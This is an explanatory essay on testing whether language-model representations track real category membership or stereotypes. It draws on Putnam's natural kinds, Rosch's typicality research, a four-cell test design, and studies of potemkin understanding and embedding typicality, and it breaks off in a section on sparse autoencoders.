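# Can interpretability methods tell concepts that track real instances from stereotypes?

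## Stereotype, membership and natural kinds

Interpretability is the part of AI research that studies what goes on inside a trained neural network. Much of it looks for internal states that go with familiar categories. For example, some pattern of numbers might be strong when a language model processes a sentence about birds and weak otherwise. Researchers often call such a pattern the model's representation of birds, but it might track whether something is a bird or whether it fits the usual description of one, with feathers, a beak and a perch in a tree.

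Fitting the stereotype of a kind and belonging to that kind usually go together, so the difference is easy to miss. Pyrite, or fool's gold, is an exception. It is an iron sulphide with a brassy yellow shine, and people have often mistaken it for gold. Suppose a model has an internal state that rises for sentences about gold rings, coins and nuggets. These examples can't show whether the state tracks gold or shiny yellow metal, because they fit both. Suppose the model then reads about a glittering yellow lump from a stream bed that shatters under a hammer and leaves a dark streak on a tile. The last two details point to pyrite, since gold flattens under a hammer and leaves a yellow streak. If the state rises anyway, it looks more like a state for shiny yellow metal than a state for gold. If it stays low for the lump but rises for gold vapour, which is neither solid nor shiny, the case that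 it tracks gold is much stronger.

### Stereotype and extension

The philosopher Hilary Putnam drew the distinction behind this example in his essay *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975). The extension of a word is the set of things it is true of, so the extension of "rabbit" is the set of rabbits. The stereotype is a standardized description of what members of the kind are normally like. For example, Putnam would describe a tiger as a large, fierce feline, yellow with black stripes, and might add that it lives in the jungle.

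In everyday English, a stereotype is a conventional and often malicious idea about a group of people. In Putnam's sense, it is a conventional idea that may be wrong but need not be malicious, and it can be about lemons or molybdenum as well as people. Machine-learning researchers mostly use the word in its social sense, as in the assumption that nurses are women. The question about gold and pyrite concerns Putnam's sense.

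On Putnam's account, stripes are part of the tiger stereotype because speakers are required to know that tigers are supposed to be striped. Someone who has no idea of this does not count as having learned the word. A survey of tigers would therefore not settle whether stripes belong to the stereotype. Putnam proposed an idealized test in which an adult with excellent English, who has never come across the word "tiger", asks people what it means. If stripes belong to the stereotype, people should typically mention them.

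It follows that a feature can be part of a stereotype without being true of every member, most members, or even any. Albino tigers and three-legged tigers are still tigers. Putnam's own example was gold, whose stereotype includes yellow although, he said, pure gold is nearly white. Pure gold is in fact yellow, but the logical point doesn't depend on the example. Some stereotypes also contain more than others. The one for "tiger" is good enough to pick out tigers in normal conditions. The one for "elm" is roughly that of a common deciduous tree, and Putnam admitted that his concept of an elm was exactly the same as his concept of a beech. Yet his word "elm" was true only of elms. He used this example, a thought experiment about a planet called Twin Earth, and the observation that speakers leave hard cases to experts to argue that nothing in a speaker's head fixes a word's extension.

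Stereotypes are still useful, and Putnam thought people could hardly communicate if most of them weren't fairly accurate. But their accuracy makes it hard to tell whether a model has learned anything more, because a system that had learned only the stereotype of a tiger would identify nearly all tigers correctly.

### Why natural kinds make good test cases

For many categories, membership depends on little more than how people use the word. Putnam's *Is Semantics Possible?* (1970) describes natural kinds, by contrast, as classes whose normal distinguishing characteristics are "held together" or explained by deep-lying mechanisms. His examples were gold, lemons, tigers and acids. A lemon's chromosomes explain both its peel and its taste, and an acid tastes sour in water because it donates protons. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* gives fundamental particles, chemical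 elements and biological species as the standard examples, and "natural" does not rule out elements made in a laboratory.

Natural kinds differ from arbitrary groupings in how much you can infer from membership. *Natural Kinds* (Khalidi, 2024) gives the example of things that are both round and green, such as Granny Smith apples, unripe oranges and some tennis balls. You can't infer anything further about an object from knowing that it belongs to this group, whereas you can infer a great deal from knowing that something is a dog or a sample of water.

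Putnam gave up on defining natural-kind words by lists of features, and instead recorded two separate things about each word, its stereotype and its extension. He first worked through possible definitions of "lemon". A plain list (yellow peel, tart taste and so on) wrongly excludes an abnormal lemon that stays green. A better definition says that a lemon belongs to a natural kind whose *normal* members have those features. But if normal lemons are in fact blue, and growers have only ever raised atypical ones, this definition absurdly implies that the yellow fruit we call lemons are not lemons. One could add a clause for kinds whose normal members people wrongly believe, or once believed, to be yellow and tart. But if some ancient people knew only a few abnormal oranges that looked and tasted like lemons, and took them to be normal for their species, then all oranges would count as lemons.

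When appearance doesn't settle whether something belongs to a natural kind, there is usually something else to examine. A chemist can establish that a sample is gold by finding that its atoms have 79 protons. A biologist can classify whales as mammals by their ancestry and anatomy, even though they are shaped like fish. Putnam imagined a piece of metal that nobody in Archimedes' time could have distinguished from gold. Archimedes would have called it gold, and he would have been wrong. The metal might separate into two others when melted, or vaporize at a different temperature, and if Archimedes had watched those experiments, he could have seen that it didn't behave like the rest of his gold. Someone testing a model can therefore get the right answer for each item from chemistry or genetics, without relying on how the item looks or how people describe it.

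There are limits to this, and they affect which kinds are worth using. "Jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which have very different chemistry but the same distinctive texture. Some diseases have a single underlying cause, but Putnam noted that others have turned out to be only clusters of symptoms. He also allowed that if explorers found animals on Mars that looked just like tigers but had a silicon-based chemistry, whether to call them tigers would depend on one's purposes.

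Philosophers also disagree about what makes things members of the same kind. Some think that every kind has an essence, usually a microscopic property, that all its members and nothing else must have. Khalidi reports that many philosophers of science doubt this and favour a looser account, on which members share a cluster of causally connected properties but no single property is required. The essence account fits chemical elements well but biological species much less well. A test that uses animals therefore needs to state a criterion of membership, such as descent, but it can do so without settling the philosophical disagreement.

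### How people represent categories

Psychologists have studied the same question about human minds for decades, and much of the vocabulary for discussing models comes from them. They started from the classical view that having a concept means knowing a definition. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science credits Ludwig Wittgenstein with a key challenge to this view. He argued that everyday categories such as games have no defining conditions, and that their members share only what he called a family resemblance.

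Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, tested that remark experimentally. They took 20 items from each of six categories (furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing). Other people had already rated the items for typicality, meaning how well each fitted their "idea or image" of the category. Oranges were rated the most typical fruit and olives the least, while chairs were rated the most typical furniture and telephones the least. Rosch and Mervis then gave 400 students a minute and a half per item to list its attributes, with 20 students describing each item. In four of the six categories, a single attribute held for all 20 items, and in the other two, none did. Even the shared attributes did little to distinguish the category, since "you eat it", for example, is true of all fruit but also of many other things.

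Next they scored each item for family resemblance. An attribute's weight is the number of items in the category that have it, from 1 to 20, and an item's score is the sum of the weights of its attributes:

$$F(x)=\sum_{a\in A(x)} n(a)$$

Here $A(x)$ is the set of attributes credited to item $x$, and $n(a)$ is the weight of attribute $a$. An item scores high when it has many attributes that are common in its category. These scores correlated strongly with the typicality ratings. In further experiments, Rosch and Mervis found that more typical items also share fewer attributes with neighbouring categories.

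This is the background to the prototype account, which says that people sort things by comparing them with a set of properties that members typically have. Typicality also affects performance: people categorize atypical members more slowly and less accurately, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. In *Principles of Categorization*, Rosch warned against concluding from such findings that people have a prototype stored in their heads. Ratings establish that some members are better examples than others, but she saw little evidence for claims about how the mind stores or processes that fact. The same caution applies to a neural network whose internal states correspond to typicality ratings.

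Typicality also differs from membership. The textbook chapter *Nature of Categories* gives the example of robins and sparrows, which are very typical birds, and penguins, which are very atypical but just as much birds. In other categories, membership itself is unclear. In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) asked 30 students which items belonged to various categories. The students agreed about typical members and unrelated items but disagreed about items of middling typicality. *Nature of Categories* reports that when people were asked the same questions twice, such as whether an olive is a fruit, they changed their answers on borderline items up to 22 percent of the time. A researcher can hardly fault a model for getting membership wrong where people have no stable view of it, which is another reason to prefer gold to kitchen utensils.

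The prototype account has two main rivals. Exemplar theorists hold that people remember particular examples, perhaps a metal spoon and a wooden spoon, and compare new things with those. Theory-based accounts give causal knowledge a larger role. Someone who knows about flu, for example, knows that it involves a virus and a runny nose, and also that the virus causes the runny nose. These accounts treat natural kinds as special because people assume that members of such a kind share some hidden property that causes their visible features. Children, for instance, say that a skunk that comes to look and act like a cat is still a skunk.

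Psychologists call that assumption psychological essentialism. It is weaker than the philosophers' doctrine because it doesn't require people to know what the hidden property is. The evidence for it is mixed. Khalidi describes experiments by Barbara Malt on water, the textbook case of a substance with a chemical essence. Adults did not count tea or saliva as water, although they believed both were almost entirely H2O, but they did count sewer water, which they believed contained much less. They seem to consider a liquid's source and function as well as its composition. Water is therefore a worse test case than it seems, because a model's internal state for "water" that departs from chemistry may reflect either a stereotype or ordinary usage.

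None of the three accounts clearly won the dispute, and most researchers now accept that people use prototypes, remembered examples and causal theories on different occasions, even for the same category. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science therefore separates a concept, the mental representation that refers to birds, from the many pieces of information a thinker uses to recognize birds and reason about them. A neural network could likewise hold information about what birds usually look like and information about which things are birds in different places. The question "stereotype or real category?" may then have no single answer for the whole model, so researchers have to ask it about each internal state separately.

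### Activations, layers and directions

A neural network is a long sequence of arithmetic operations on lists of numbers, and its internal states are the lists it computes along the way. A language model first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a list of numbers, often several thousand long. The lists then pass through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies and adds the incoming numbers using weights learned in training, applies a simple non-linear function, and passes new lists to the next layer. In the transformer, the design behind most current language models, a layer also moves information between tokens, so the list for "bank" can be different after "river" than after "savings". Image models process patches or regions of a picture in much the same way.

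An activation is the list of numbers a model computes for one token at one layer. Activations change with the input, unlike the model's weights, which are fixed after training. A sentence produces a separate activation for each token at each layer, so any claim about "the model's representation of gold" has to specify which token and layer the researcher examined.

Geometry makes these lists easier to think about. Two numbers locate a point on a map, and three locate a point in a room. A list of 4,000 numbers locates a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions, which nobody can picture but which obeys the same rules. A direction in that space is an arrow, and one can write it as a list of the same length as the activation. To find how far an activation $h$ lies along a direction $v$ of length 1, multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results:

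$$h\cdot v = h_1v_1 + h_2v_2 + \dots + h_dv_d$$

Many interpretability methods use the working assumption that a category corresponds to a direction, so that a larger projection onto that direction means more of the category. A network could also encode a category as a curved region or spread it over several directions.

Suppose each activation has three numbers, direction A is (0.6, 0.8, 0), and direction B is (0, 0, 1).

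| Animal in the text | Activation | Along A | Along B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | (2, 1, 3) | 2.0 | 3 |
| Penguin | (1, 0.5, 3) | 1.0 | 3 |
| Bat | (1.5, 1, −3) | 1.7 | −3 |
| Trout | (0, 0.25, −3) | 0.2 | −3 |

The bat scores higher than the penguin along A, as we would expect if A represented something like "small flying animal". Both birds score 3 along B, and both non-birds score −3. Both directions are present in the same activations. A researcher who looked only at robins and trout would find that each direction separates them perfectly, and could label either one "bird".

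## How to test whether a representation follows membership or resemblance

Robins and trout alone cannot separate directions A and B because membership and resemblance agree for both. A test of an internal state also needs cases where membership and resemblance disagree, such as penguins and bats.

### The four-cell test

The four-cell test crosses membership with resemblance and uses the same number of items in each cell. Each letter below stands for the mean response to the items in one cell.

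| | Resembles typical members | Does not resemble them |
|---|---|---|
| **Member** | Typical members, such as robins (a) | Atypical members, such as penguins (b) |
| **Non-member** | Lookalikes, such as bats (c) | Dissimilar non-members, such as trout (d) |

The response can be an activation's score along a direction, or it can be the share of items to which a model answers "yes". Either way, two differences summarize the result:

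$$\text{membership effect}=\frac{(a+b)-(c+d)}{2}\qquad \text{resemblance effect}=\frac{(a+c)-(b+d)}{2}$$

The membership effect is the average response to members minus the average response to non-members. The resemblance effect is the average response to items that resemble the stereotype minus the average response to items that don't. Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra used a similar design, crossing taxonomy with similarity, to study how language models extend a property from one category to another.

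In the earlier example, direction B gave 3 for both birds and −3 for both non-birds, so its membership effect is 6 and its resemblance effect is 0. Direction A gave 2.0, 1.0, 1.7 and 0.2, so its membership effect is 0.55 and its resemblance effect is 1.25.

A has a membership effect even if it represents something like "small flying animal", because the cells are badly matched. A penguin has wings and feathers, so it is more like a typical bird than a trout is, and a state that followed only resemblance would still respond more to penguins than to trout. The membership effect is a clean measure only if lookalikes resemble typical members as much as typical members resemble one another, and if atypical members are as unlike typical members as the dissimilar non-members are. A researcher would have to check this with similarity ratings or feature lists, and also check for confounds in wording.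 For example, "bird" may appear near "penguin" in text far more often than near "bat", and a state that followed this association would seem to follow membership.

The two effects also don't measure how membership and resemblance combine. Suppose one state responds only to typical members (a = 1, and the rest 0), while another responds to everything except dissimilar non-members (a = b = c = 1, and d = 0). Both states have membership and resemblance effects of 0.5, although the first responds only if an item is a member *and* looks like one, and the second responds if either is true. A third difference, [(a + d) − (b + c)]/2, separates them, since it is 0.5 for the first and −0.5 for the second, but reporting all four means is simpler.

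An ordinary accuracy score can hide all of this. Imagine a detector that says "bird" whenever an animal resembles a typical bird. It is right about every typical member and every dissimilar non-member, and wrong about every atypical member and every lookalike. If 90 percent of the test cases are typical members or dissimilar non-members, it scores 90 percent. On an equal four-cell test it scores 50 percent, and on atypical members and lookalikes alone it scores 0. The detector is the same each time, and only the mix of cases has changed. In general, if $p$ is the share of cases in which membership and resemblance agree,

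$$\text{accuracy}=p\times(\text{accuracy where they agree})+(1-p)\times(\text{accuracy where they disagree})$$

With $p=0.9$, a perfect detector of birds could beat the resemblance detector by only 10 percentage points. On the equal test, a coin toss and the resemblance detector would both score 50 percent, but the coin toss would get about half of each cell right, while the resemblance detector gets two cells entirely right and two entirely wrong. Reporting only the overall score hides this difference.

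### What counts as an instance

To fill the cells, a researcher has to decide what kind of item to use. Studies use the term "instance" for things as different as the word "penguin", a story about a lump of yellow metal, and a photograph.

Many tests use the names of subcategories, such as "penguin" and "robin." These names are easy to collect, and nobody disputes which of them refer to birds. But the word "penguin" doesn't describe the animal, so any information the model uses about penguins, including the fact that they are birds, has to come from training. That fact may have appeared thousands of times in the training data, so a state that responds to "penguin" might reflect a memorized pairing of "penguin" and "bird." It shows little about how the model would treat a bird that was absent from its training data.

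Described individuals avoid some of this. The lump from the stream bed has no name in the text, and the writer can choose which properties to mention. The writer can keep the yellow glitter fixed and change only whether the lump shatters or flattens under a hammer, so a few words turn a lookalike into a member. But the text has to contain enough to settle the answer. If a description mentions only colour and shine, "gold" is a reasonable guess and should not count as a failure to track gold.

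Images and measurements of specimens come closest to what "instance" ordinarily means, because a specimen's membership doesn't depend on anyone's description of it. An assay or a DNA test can supply the label. But a photograph may not contain the information that separates gold from pyrite, so an image model that confuses them may be doing as well as any system could with that input. And a DNA sequence doesn't look like anything to most people, so a researcher would have to define resemblance for DNA sequences before choosing lookalikes.

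A result about one of these may not hold for the others. For example, a direction that separates bird names from mammal names may not help classify a paragraph about an unnamed animal with fur and leathery wings.

### Defining a concept and applying it

Before looking inside a model, one can check whether its general descriptions agree with its treatment of cases in its written outputs. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that they often don't. The term comes from Potemkin villages, façades built to look like real settlements.

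Mancoridis and colleagues define an interpretation of a concept as a function $f$ that sorts pieces of text into valid and invalid uses, and $f^*$ is the correct one. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. For example, someone who thinks a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables will write haikus that are all wrong in the same way. A short exam can therefore be enough to test whether a person understands a concept. A minimal set of questions $S$ is called a keystone if no human with a wrong interpretation could answer all of them correctly. A model with interpretation $f$ has potemkin understanding if $f(x)=f^*(x)$ for every question $x$ in $S$ but $f\neq f^*$. If models can misunderstand concepts in ways that people don't, passing the exam shows much less about them.

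Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques such as the haiku, 9 ideas from game theory such as Nash equilibrium, and 11 psychological biases such as the sunk cost fallacy. The models' definitions were correct 94.2 percent of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers tested whether it could also classify examples of the concept, generate an example under stated constraints, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit.

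GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first and third lines rhyme. When asked to complete a poem whose first line ended in "out", it ended the third line with "soft". It then correctly answered that "out" and "soft" don't rhyme.

The "potemkin rate" is the share of questions a model answers wrong after correctly defining the concept. For classification, the reported rate is double that share, so a model that guesses on the yes-or-no questions, and gets half of them wrong, scores 1. The rates for generating and editing are not doubled.

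| Task | Printed rate | Answers wrong | Lowest error rate | Highest error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying | 0.55 | about 27.5% | 23.5% (DeepSeek-R1) | 33% (Qwen2-VL) |
| Generating | 0.40 | 40% | 23% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 62% (Qwen2-VL) |
| Editing | 0.40 | 40% | 29% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 52% (DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL) |

A second version of the paper by Mancoridis and colleagues lists the overall rate for classifying as 0.44. This is probably an error, because the seven models' figures are the same in both versions and average 0.55.

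The LessWrong post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* objects that the doubling makes the numbers look worse and harder to read. That is fair for classification, but the post also halves the other two columns, which understates those errors. Its more serious objection is that students memorize definitions they can't apply, so a correct definition doesn't establish understanding in humans either, and that the study has no human baseline. The post's author still guesses that people would do better than a 20 to 30 percent error rate.

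Mancoridis and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They simulated stricter keystones, which required a correct definition and several correct classifications, and then tested the models on ten further questions. Performance improved only modestly. They responded to the worry that the tasks are too hard by giving examples of mistakes that they thought no person who understood the concept would make. This reply is weak because they chose the examples and didn't give the test to any people.

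The breakdown by subject gives some reason to take the worry about labels seriously. Classification errors were highest for psychological biases, at 31 to 41 percent depending on the model. The items were posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and the correct answer was the majority vote of three psychologists on whether the writer showed a bias such as naive cynicism. Experts could reasonably disagree about that. Errors ran from 9 to about 27 percent in game theory, where a pair of strategies either is or isn't an equilibrium. Bad labels are a problem elsewhere too. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) audited six physics benchmarks and traced 63 percent of the apparent errors it examined to faults in the benchmarks.

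The order reverses for generation. Two of the models failed every game theory item, but these items had requirements such as a three-by-three payoff table with no repeated numbers and an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes. A model could use the right definition of "Pareto-optimal" and still make mistakes with the numbers. Each model also gave only one answer per concept, so each model's figure for a subject is based on at most a dozen answers.

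In a further experiment that used no outside labels, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models write examples and non-examples of each concept, then asked each model, in a separate query, whether each text it had written was an example. With the paper's doubling of the scores undone, the models contradicted themselves about 11 percent of the time overall, but the rate varied widely, from about 32 percent for GPT-4o to less than 2 percent for the reasoning model o3-mini. These contradictions are harder to attribute to grader error, and they suggest that a model can use different criteria when it writes an example and when it judges one.

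All of these models are old, and the evidence about later ones is mixed. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) tested models on problems about where competing firms should locate. GPT-4.1-mini described a correct strategy in roughly 30 percent of cases but carried one out in only 1 of 135. GPT-5-mini acted correctly in 7 to 26 percent of cases, depending on the condition, and its gap between describing and acting was mostly smaller than GPT-4.1-mini's. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) gave models questions about documents that use familiar words in special senses. GPT-5.6-terra and GPT-6-astra rarely had trouble applying a definition once it was in front of them. Applying a supplied definition is easier than recalling one and applying it unprompted, but this result still makes it risky to assume that the 2025 error rates describe current models.

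Even taken at face value, the potemkin results don't show that the models followed stereotypes. The definition of a haiku, which is not a natural kind, is a rule for deciding which poems count as haiku, whereas the stereotype of a tiger is a description that some tigers don't fit. Mancoridis and colleagues also scored their examples as true or false without sorting them by typicality, so the models' errors could be lookalikes they accepted, atypical cases they rejected, or neither.

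### Describing a group and matching its members

*Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg, 2026) directly compared a model's account of a group with what members of the group said. The paper uses "stereotype" in its social sense, and its groups, such as Republicans and Democrats or introverts and extroverts, are not natural kinds. But its comparison between a general description and the actual members is still the relevant one.

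The study used four Rorschach inkblots and eight pieces of abstract art, chosen because they have no settled meaning that a model could have read about. In the first task, 300 people each looked at four of the images and gave three objects, three concepts and one feeling that came to mind. They also reported which groups they belonged to. In the second task, for each of five pairs of groups, 300 other people predicted what members of both groups would say. GPT-4o mini and Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct did both tasks. For the first, they were given an identity, such as "You are a Republican".

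Zhao and colleagues measured how far two groups' answers differed by having a classifier guess the group from each set of words. A score near 50 percent means the two groups' answers are hard to tell apart. The ranges below cover all five pairs and two classifiers.

| Who answered | Own answers, or answers in an assigned identity | Predictions about groups |
|---|---|---|
| People | 46–60% | 57–79% |
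| GPT-4o mini | 51–83% | 71–100% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 56–84% | 72–97% |

It was almost impossible to tell from people's own answers which group they belonged to. When people predicted each group's answers, they exaggerated the differences somewhat, and the models exaggerated them much more. On politics, for example, GPT-4o mini as the classifier scored 49 percent on people's own answers and 65 percent on their predictions. For GPT-4o mini's own answers and predictions, the scores were 51 and 90 percent. The models' predictions also used different words from people's actual answers. Zhao and colleagues call this "stereotype hallucination" because the models seemed to make up differences, whereas people exaggerated small ones.

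There are two reasons to be careful with the figures. First, the instructions for the prediction task falsely stated that research had found significant differences between the groups. Zhao and colleagues report that the models received the same prompts as the people, so any stark differences a model described may partly reflect that false statement. Second, the classifiers were GPT-4o mini and Llama themselves, which may be good at recognizing clichés that models produce and poor at detecting real patterns in what people say. Each classifier gave high scores to the other model's predictions as well as its own, which eases the second concern somewhat, but two language models can share the same clichés.

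Zhao and colleagues also consider the objection that it is unfair to compare hundreds of individuals with one model prompted repeatedly. They gave GPT-4o mini a participant's answers to three images and asked it to predict that person's answers to the fourth. The model's answers became more varied, but were still less varied than people's. In the abstract, they call this fine-tuning, which usually means further training, and report that the hallucinated stereotypes persisted. According to the methods section, however, they only added the participant's answers to the prompt, and did so only for the first task. The experiment therefore provides evidence about whether the model can imitate individuals, but doesn't show whether such information would correct its account of a group.

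Both models were small or old when the study appeared in July 2026, and its discussion recommends testing larger ones. The result is good evidence that these two models could confidently describe a group in a way that its members' answers didn't support, but it doesn't establish the same for every current model or for concepts such as gold and birds.

### Why behaviour does not reveal the representation

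Quite different internal states can lead a model to the same answer, so the answers in these studies don't by themselves show that the models had stereotype-like representations.

The toy directions show how a model can represent membership without using it in its answers. Suppose a model outputs "bird" whenever an activation scores above 1.5 along direction A. It will label the robin and the bat as birds but not the penguin or the trout, just as a pure resemblance detector would. Yet direction B, in the same activations, separates birds from non-birds perfectly. Someone who saw only the answers would wrongly conclude that nothing inside the model followed membership.

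It is just as easy to mistake resemblance for membership. A model that judges animals by resemblance could pass a four-cell test made of familiar names if it had also memorized exceptions, such as that penguins are birds and bats aren't. Its answers would look the same as those of a model with a single state that tracked birds. Describing individual animals instead of naming familiar kinds would make the memorized list less useful, but correct answers still wouldn't show which internal states produced them.

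A model's measured performance also depends on how it is tested. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) tested models' grasp of grammar both from the probabilities they assigned and from their answers to prompts. For the languages with the most training data, the Gemma 3 base model with 1 billion parameters scored 47 percentage points higher when tested on probabilities than when prompted. At 27 billion parameters, the difference was 7 points. A researcher who used only prompts would have badly underestimated the smaller model.

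*The Concrete-Arbitrary Gap* (2026) tested four models on logically identical problems about relations, worded either in ordinary kinship terms or with invented words that the prompt defined. The models did better with the kinship terms. The paper states explicitly that this gap in accuracy doesn't test whether the models have a general representation of the relations or depend on familiar vocabulary. They might have a general operation that they apply less reliably to unfamiliar words.

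*Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (2025) found that giving models definitions and examples often improved their explanations without making their classifications more accurate. On a hate-speech dataset, a definition with a few examples raised the quality of explanations sixfold. The paper suggests, from this behaviour, that explaining and classifying rely on partly distinct subsystems. The same pattern could also arise if both drew on one representation and the model mainly learned from the supplied text how a good explanation should read.

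Researchers have to examine a model's activations to decide between such possibilities. *Before the Word* (2026) looks for traces of a thing's name in the internal states of small language models that have read a description of it. In some cases, the model can't produce the name but does pick out the matching description. One model, Qwen, did this for 65 items, compared with 30 that it named correctly, although according to the paper, the answer format and the model's limited ability may explain many of the failures. Outsiders can't use this method on closed frontier models because they can see the models' answers but not their activations.

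## Distances between concepts and typicality

Researchers can compare concepts without training anything by measuring how far apart a model's activations are for words such as "robin", "penguin" and "chair". If birds form a group inside the model, robins and penguins should be closer to each other than to chairs. If that group also has a stereotype at its centre, robins should be closer than penguins to the activation for "bird".

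### Similarity, clusters and ranks

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. It compares the directions of two activations, $u$ and $v$, and ignores their lengths:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The numerator is the same product that gives an activation's score along a direction, and $\lVert u\rVert$ is the length of $u$, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A similarity of 1 means that the activations point the same way, 0 that they are at right angles, and −1 that they point in opposite directions. In the toy example, the robin's activation was (2, 1, 3) and the penguin's was (1, 0.5, 3). Their product is 11.5 and their lengths are about 3.74 and 3.20, so their similarity is 0.96. The bat's activation was (1.5, 1, −3), and its similarity to the robin's is −0.38.

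A clustering algorithm then sorts the items into groups. The common k-means algorithm places $K$ centres in the space, assigns each item to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its items, and repeats until nothing changes. The researcher sets $K$ to the number of human categories and compares the resulting groups with those categories, often using adjusted mutual information (AMI):

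$$\text{AMI}=\frac{I(U;V)-E[I]}{\max(H(U),H(V))-E[I]}$$

Here $U$ is the set of human categories and $V$ is the set of clusters. $I(U;V)$ measures how much knowing an item's cluster reduces uncertainty about its category, $E[I]$ is the reduction expected by chance, and $H$ measures the uncertainty about which group an item is in. Identical groupings score 1, and random ones score about 0.

To test for typicality, the researcher computes each member's similarity to the category name and checks whether the order matches people's ratings. Spearman's rank correlation does this. With no ties,

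$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of items and $d_i$ is the difference between an item's two ranks. Suppose the results for five birds were as follows.

| Bird | Rank in human ratings | Similarity to "bird" | Rank in similarity | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | 1 | 0.62 | 2 | 1 |
| Sparrow | 2 | 0.66 | 1 | 1 |
| Hawk | 3 | 0.58 | 3 | 0 |
| Duck | 4 | 0.41 | 5 | 1 |
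| Penguin | 5 | 0.47 | 4 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4, so $\rho=1-24/120=0.8$, which is a close match.

### How well models match human categories

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, ran both tests on more than 40 open models, including Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with up to 72 billion parameters. They used 1,049 items from the classic experiments of Rosch and of McCloskey and Glucksberg. For each item, they took the word's static embedding, the fixed list of numbers a model starts from before any layer processes the text. They also took the word's activations at every layer in the sentence "This is a [word]."

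All the models grouped the items better than chance. Shani and colleagues report an average AMI of about 0.45 for static embeddings and 0.55 at each model's best layer. BERT-large, an older model with only 340 million parameters, reached 0.60. But the 0.45 average is inconsistent with the paper's appendix, where no model's static embeddings score above 0.29 on any dataset and most score below 0.1.

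The match with typicality was much weaker. The ranges below cover the three datasets.

| Model | Correlation, static embeddings | Correlation, layer with the best clusters |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP text encoder (ViT-B/32) | 0.29 to 0.53 | 0.06 to 0.15 |
| Word2Vec | 0.35 to 0.44 | has no layers |
| BERT-large | 0.25 to 0.38 | −0.12 to 0.15 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.11 to 0.16 | −0.14 to 0.09 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.15 to 0.16 | −0.11 to 0.05 |

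Word2Vec, a 2013 method that learns from which words occur near each other, matched people's typicality ratings better than the large language models did. The language model layers that separated the categories best generally matched those ratings less closely than the static embeddings did.

The paper is not entirely clear about what these correlations measure. The main text describes similarity to the category's name, but the captions describe similarity to the centre of the category's cluster, which could rank the items differently. The captions also say that higher human scores mean *less* typical items. If so, a positive correlation would mean that a model places atypical items nearer the centre. Shani and colleagues presumably reversed one of the scales, but they don't say so.

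A more basic problem is that the human categories in these datasets don't match the sets of things that actually belong to them. Rosch's 1973 data include the bat as an atypical bird, and McCloskey and Glucksberg's include a bandaid as a poor example of clothing. A model would get a higher clustering score if its activations grouped the bat with the robin than if they kept the two apart, because the grouping agrees with people's judgments. A four-cell test is supposed to catch that grouping as a mistake.

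Shani and colleagues also argue that models compress categories more efficiently than people do and lose nuance as a result. They score a grouping by adding a measure of its complexity to the average squared distance between items and the centres of their groups. The clusters that k-means finds in the models' embeddings score better than the human categories. But this comparison favours the clusters, because k-means is designed to make those squared distances small, whereas people didn't form their categories to fit a model's embedding space.

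### Typicality in what models write

A model may have information about typicality even if typicality correlates only weakly with cosine similarity. *The One-Word Census* (2026) compared the answers of 105 models with those of people asked to name members of a category. Oak made up 95 percent of the models' answers in its category but only 31 percent of people's first responses. However, the models' top answer matched people's in only five of the 14 categories with full human data.

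*How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues, 2025) tests typicality through the probabilities that models assign to sentences. The researchers asked 365 Italian speakers for examples of 187 everyday categories. They then paired examples that people had come up with more readily with ones they had come up with less readily, and checked whether a model gave the first kind a higher probability. For instance, "a glass tumbler is a type of glass" should be more probable than "a shot glass is a type of glass". The best model, Llama-3.1-70B, got 61 to 73 percent of the pairs right, depending on how many examples people had given for the category, compared with 50 percent expected by chance.

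The models were much better at recognizing a category from a list of its members, choosing correctly from 187 options 84 to 98 percent of the time. Some of this accuracy may come from the wording, because many of the Italian names contain the category name. For example, "abete di Natale" (Christmas fir) contains "abete" (fir). Pedrotti and colleagues also cite a 2024 study in which ChatGPT's typicality ratings were comparable to people's. A model can evidently produce reasonable ratings even if the cosine similarity between its activations doesn't reveal them.

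Models may also learn typicality from simple patterns in text. *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?* (Misra, Ettinger and Rayz, 2021) measured the probability models assigned to "bird" after "A robin is a" and compared the results with Rosch's ratings. The correlations ranged from 0.24 to 0.41. A baseline that used only the statistics of sequences of up to five words in Wikipedia did about as well as some of the smaller neural networks.

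### Repeating the tests with sparse features

A sparse autoencoder represents an activation with a few features from a large dictionary, and many of these features seem to have recognizable meanings. Comparing the features that two words activate might therefore match human similarity judgments better than comparing their raw activations. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested this in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, using the items that Shani and colleagues collected.

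They measured the overlap between the two words' sets of active features, $A$ and $B$, with Jaccard similarity:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

The similarity between two words is the number of features that both activate, divided by the number that at least one of them activates. If "robin" and "penguin" each activated 60 features and had 30 in common, their similarity would be 30/90, or about 0.33.

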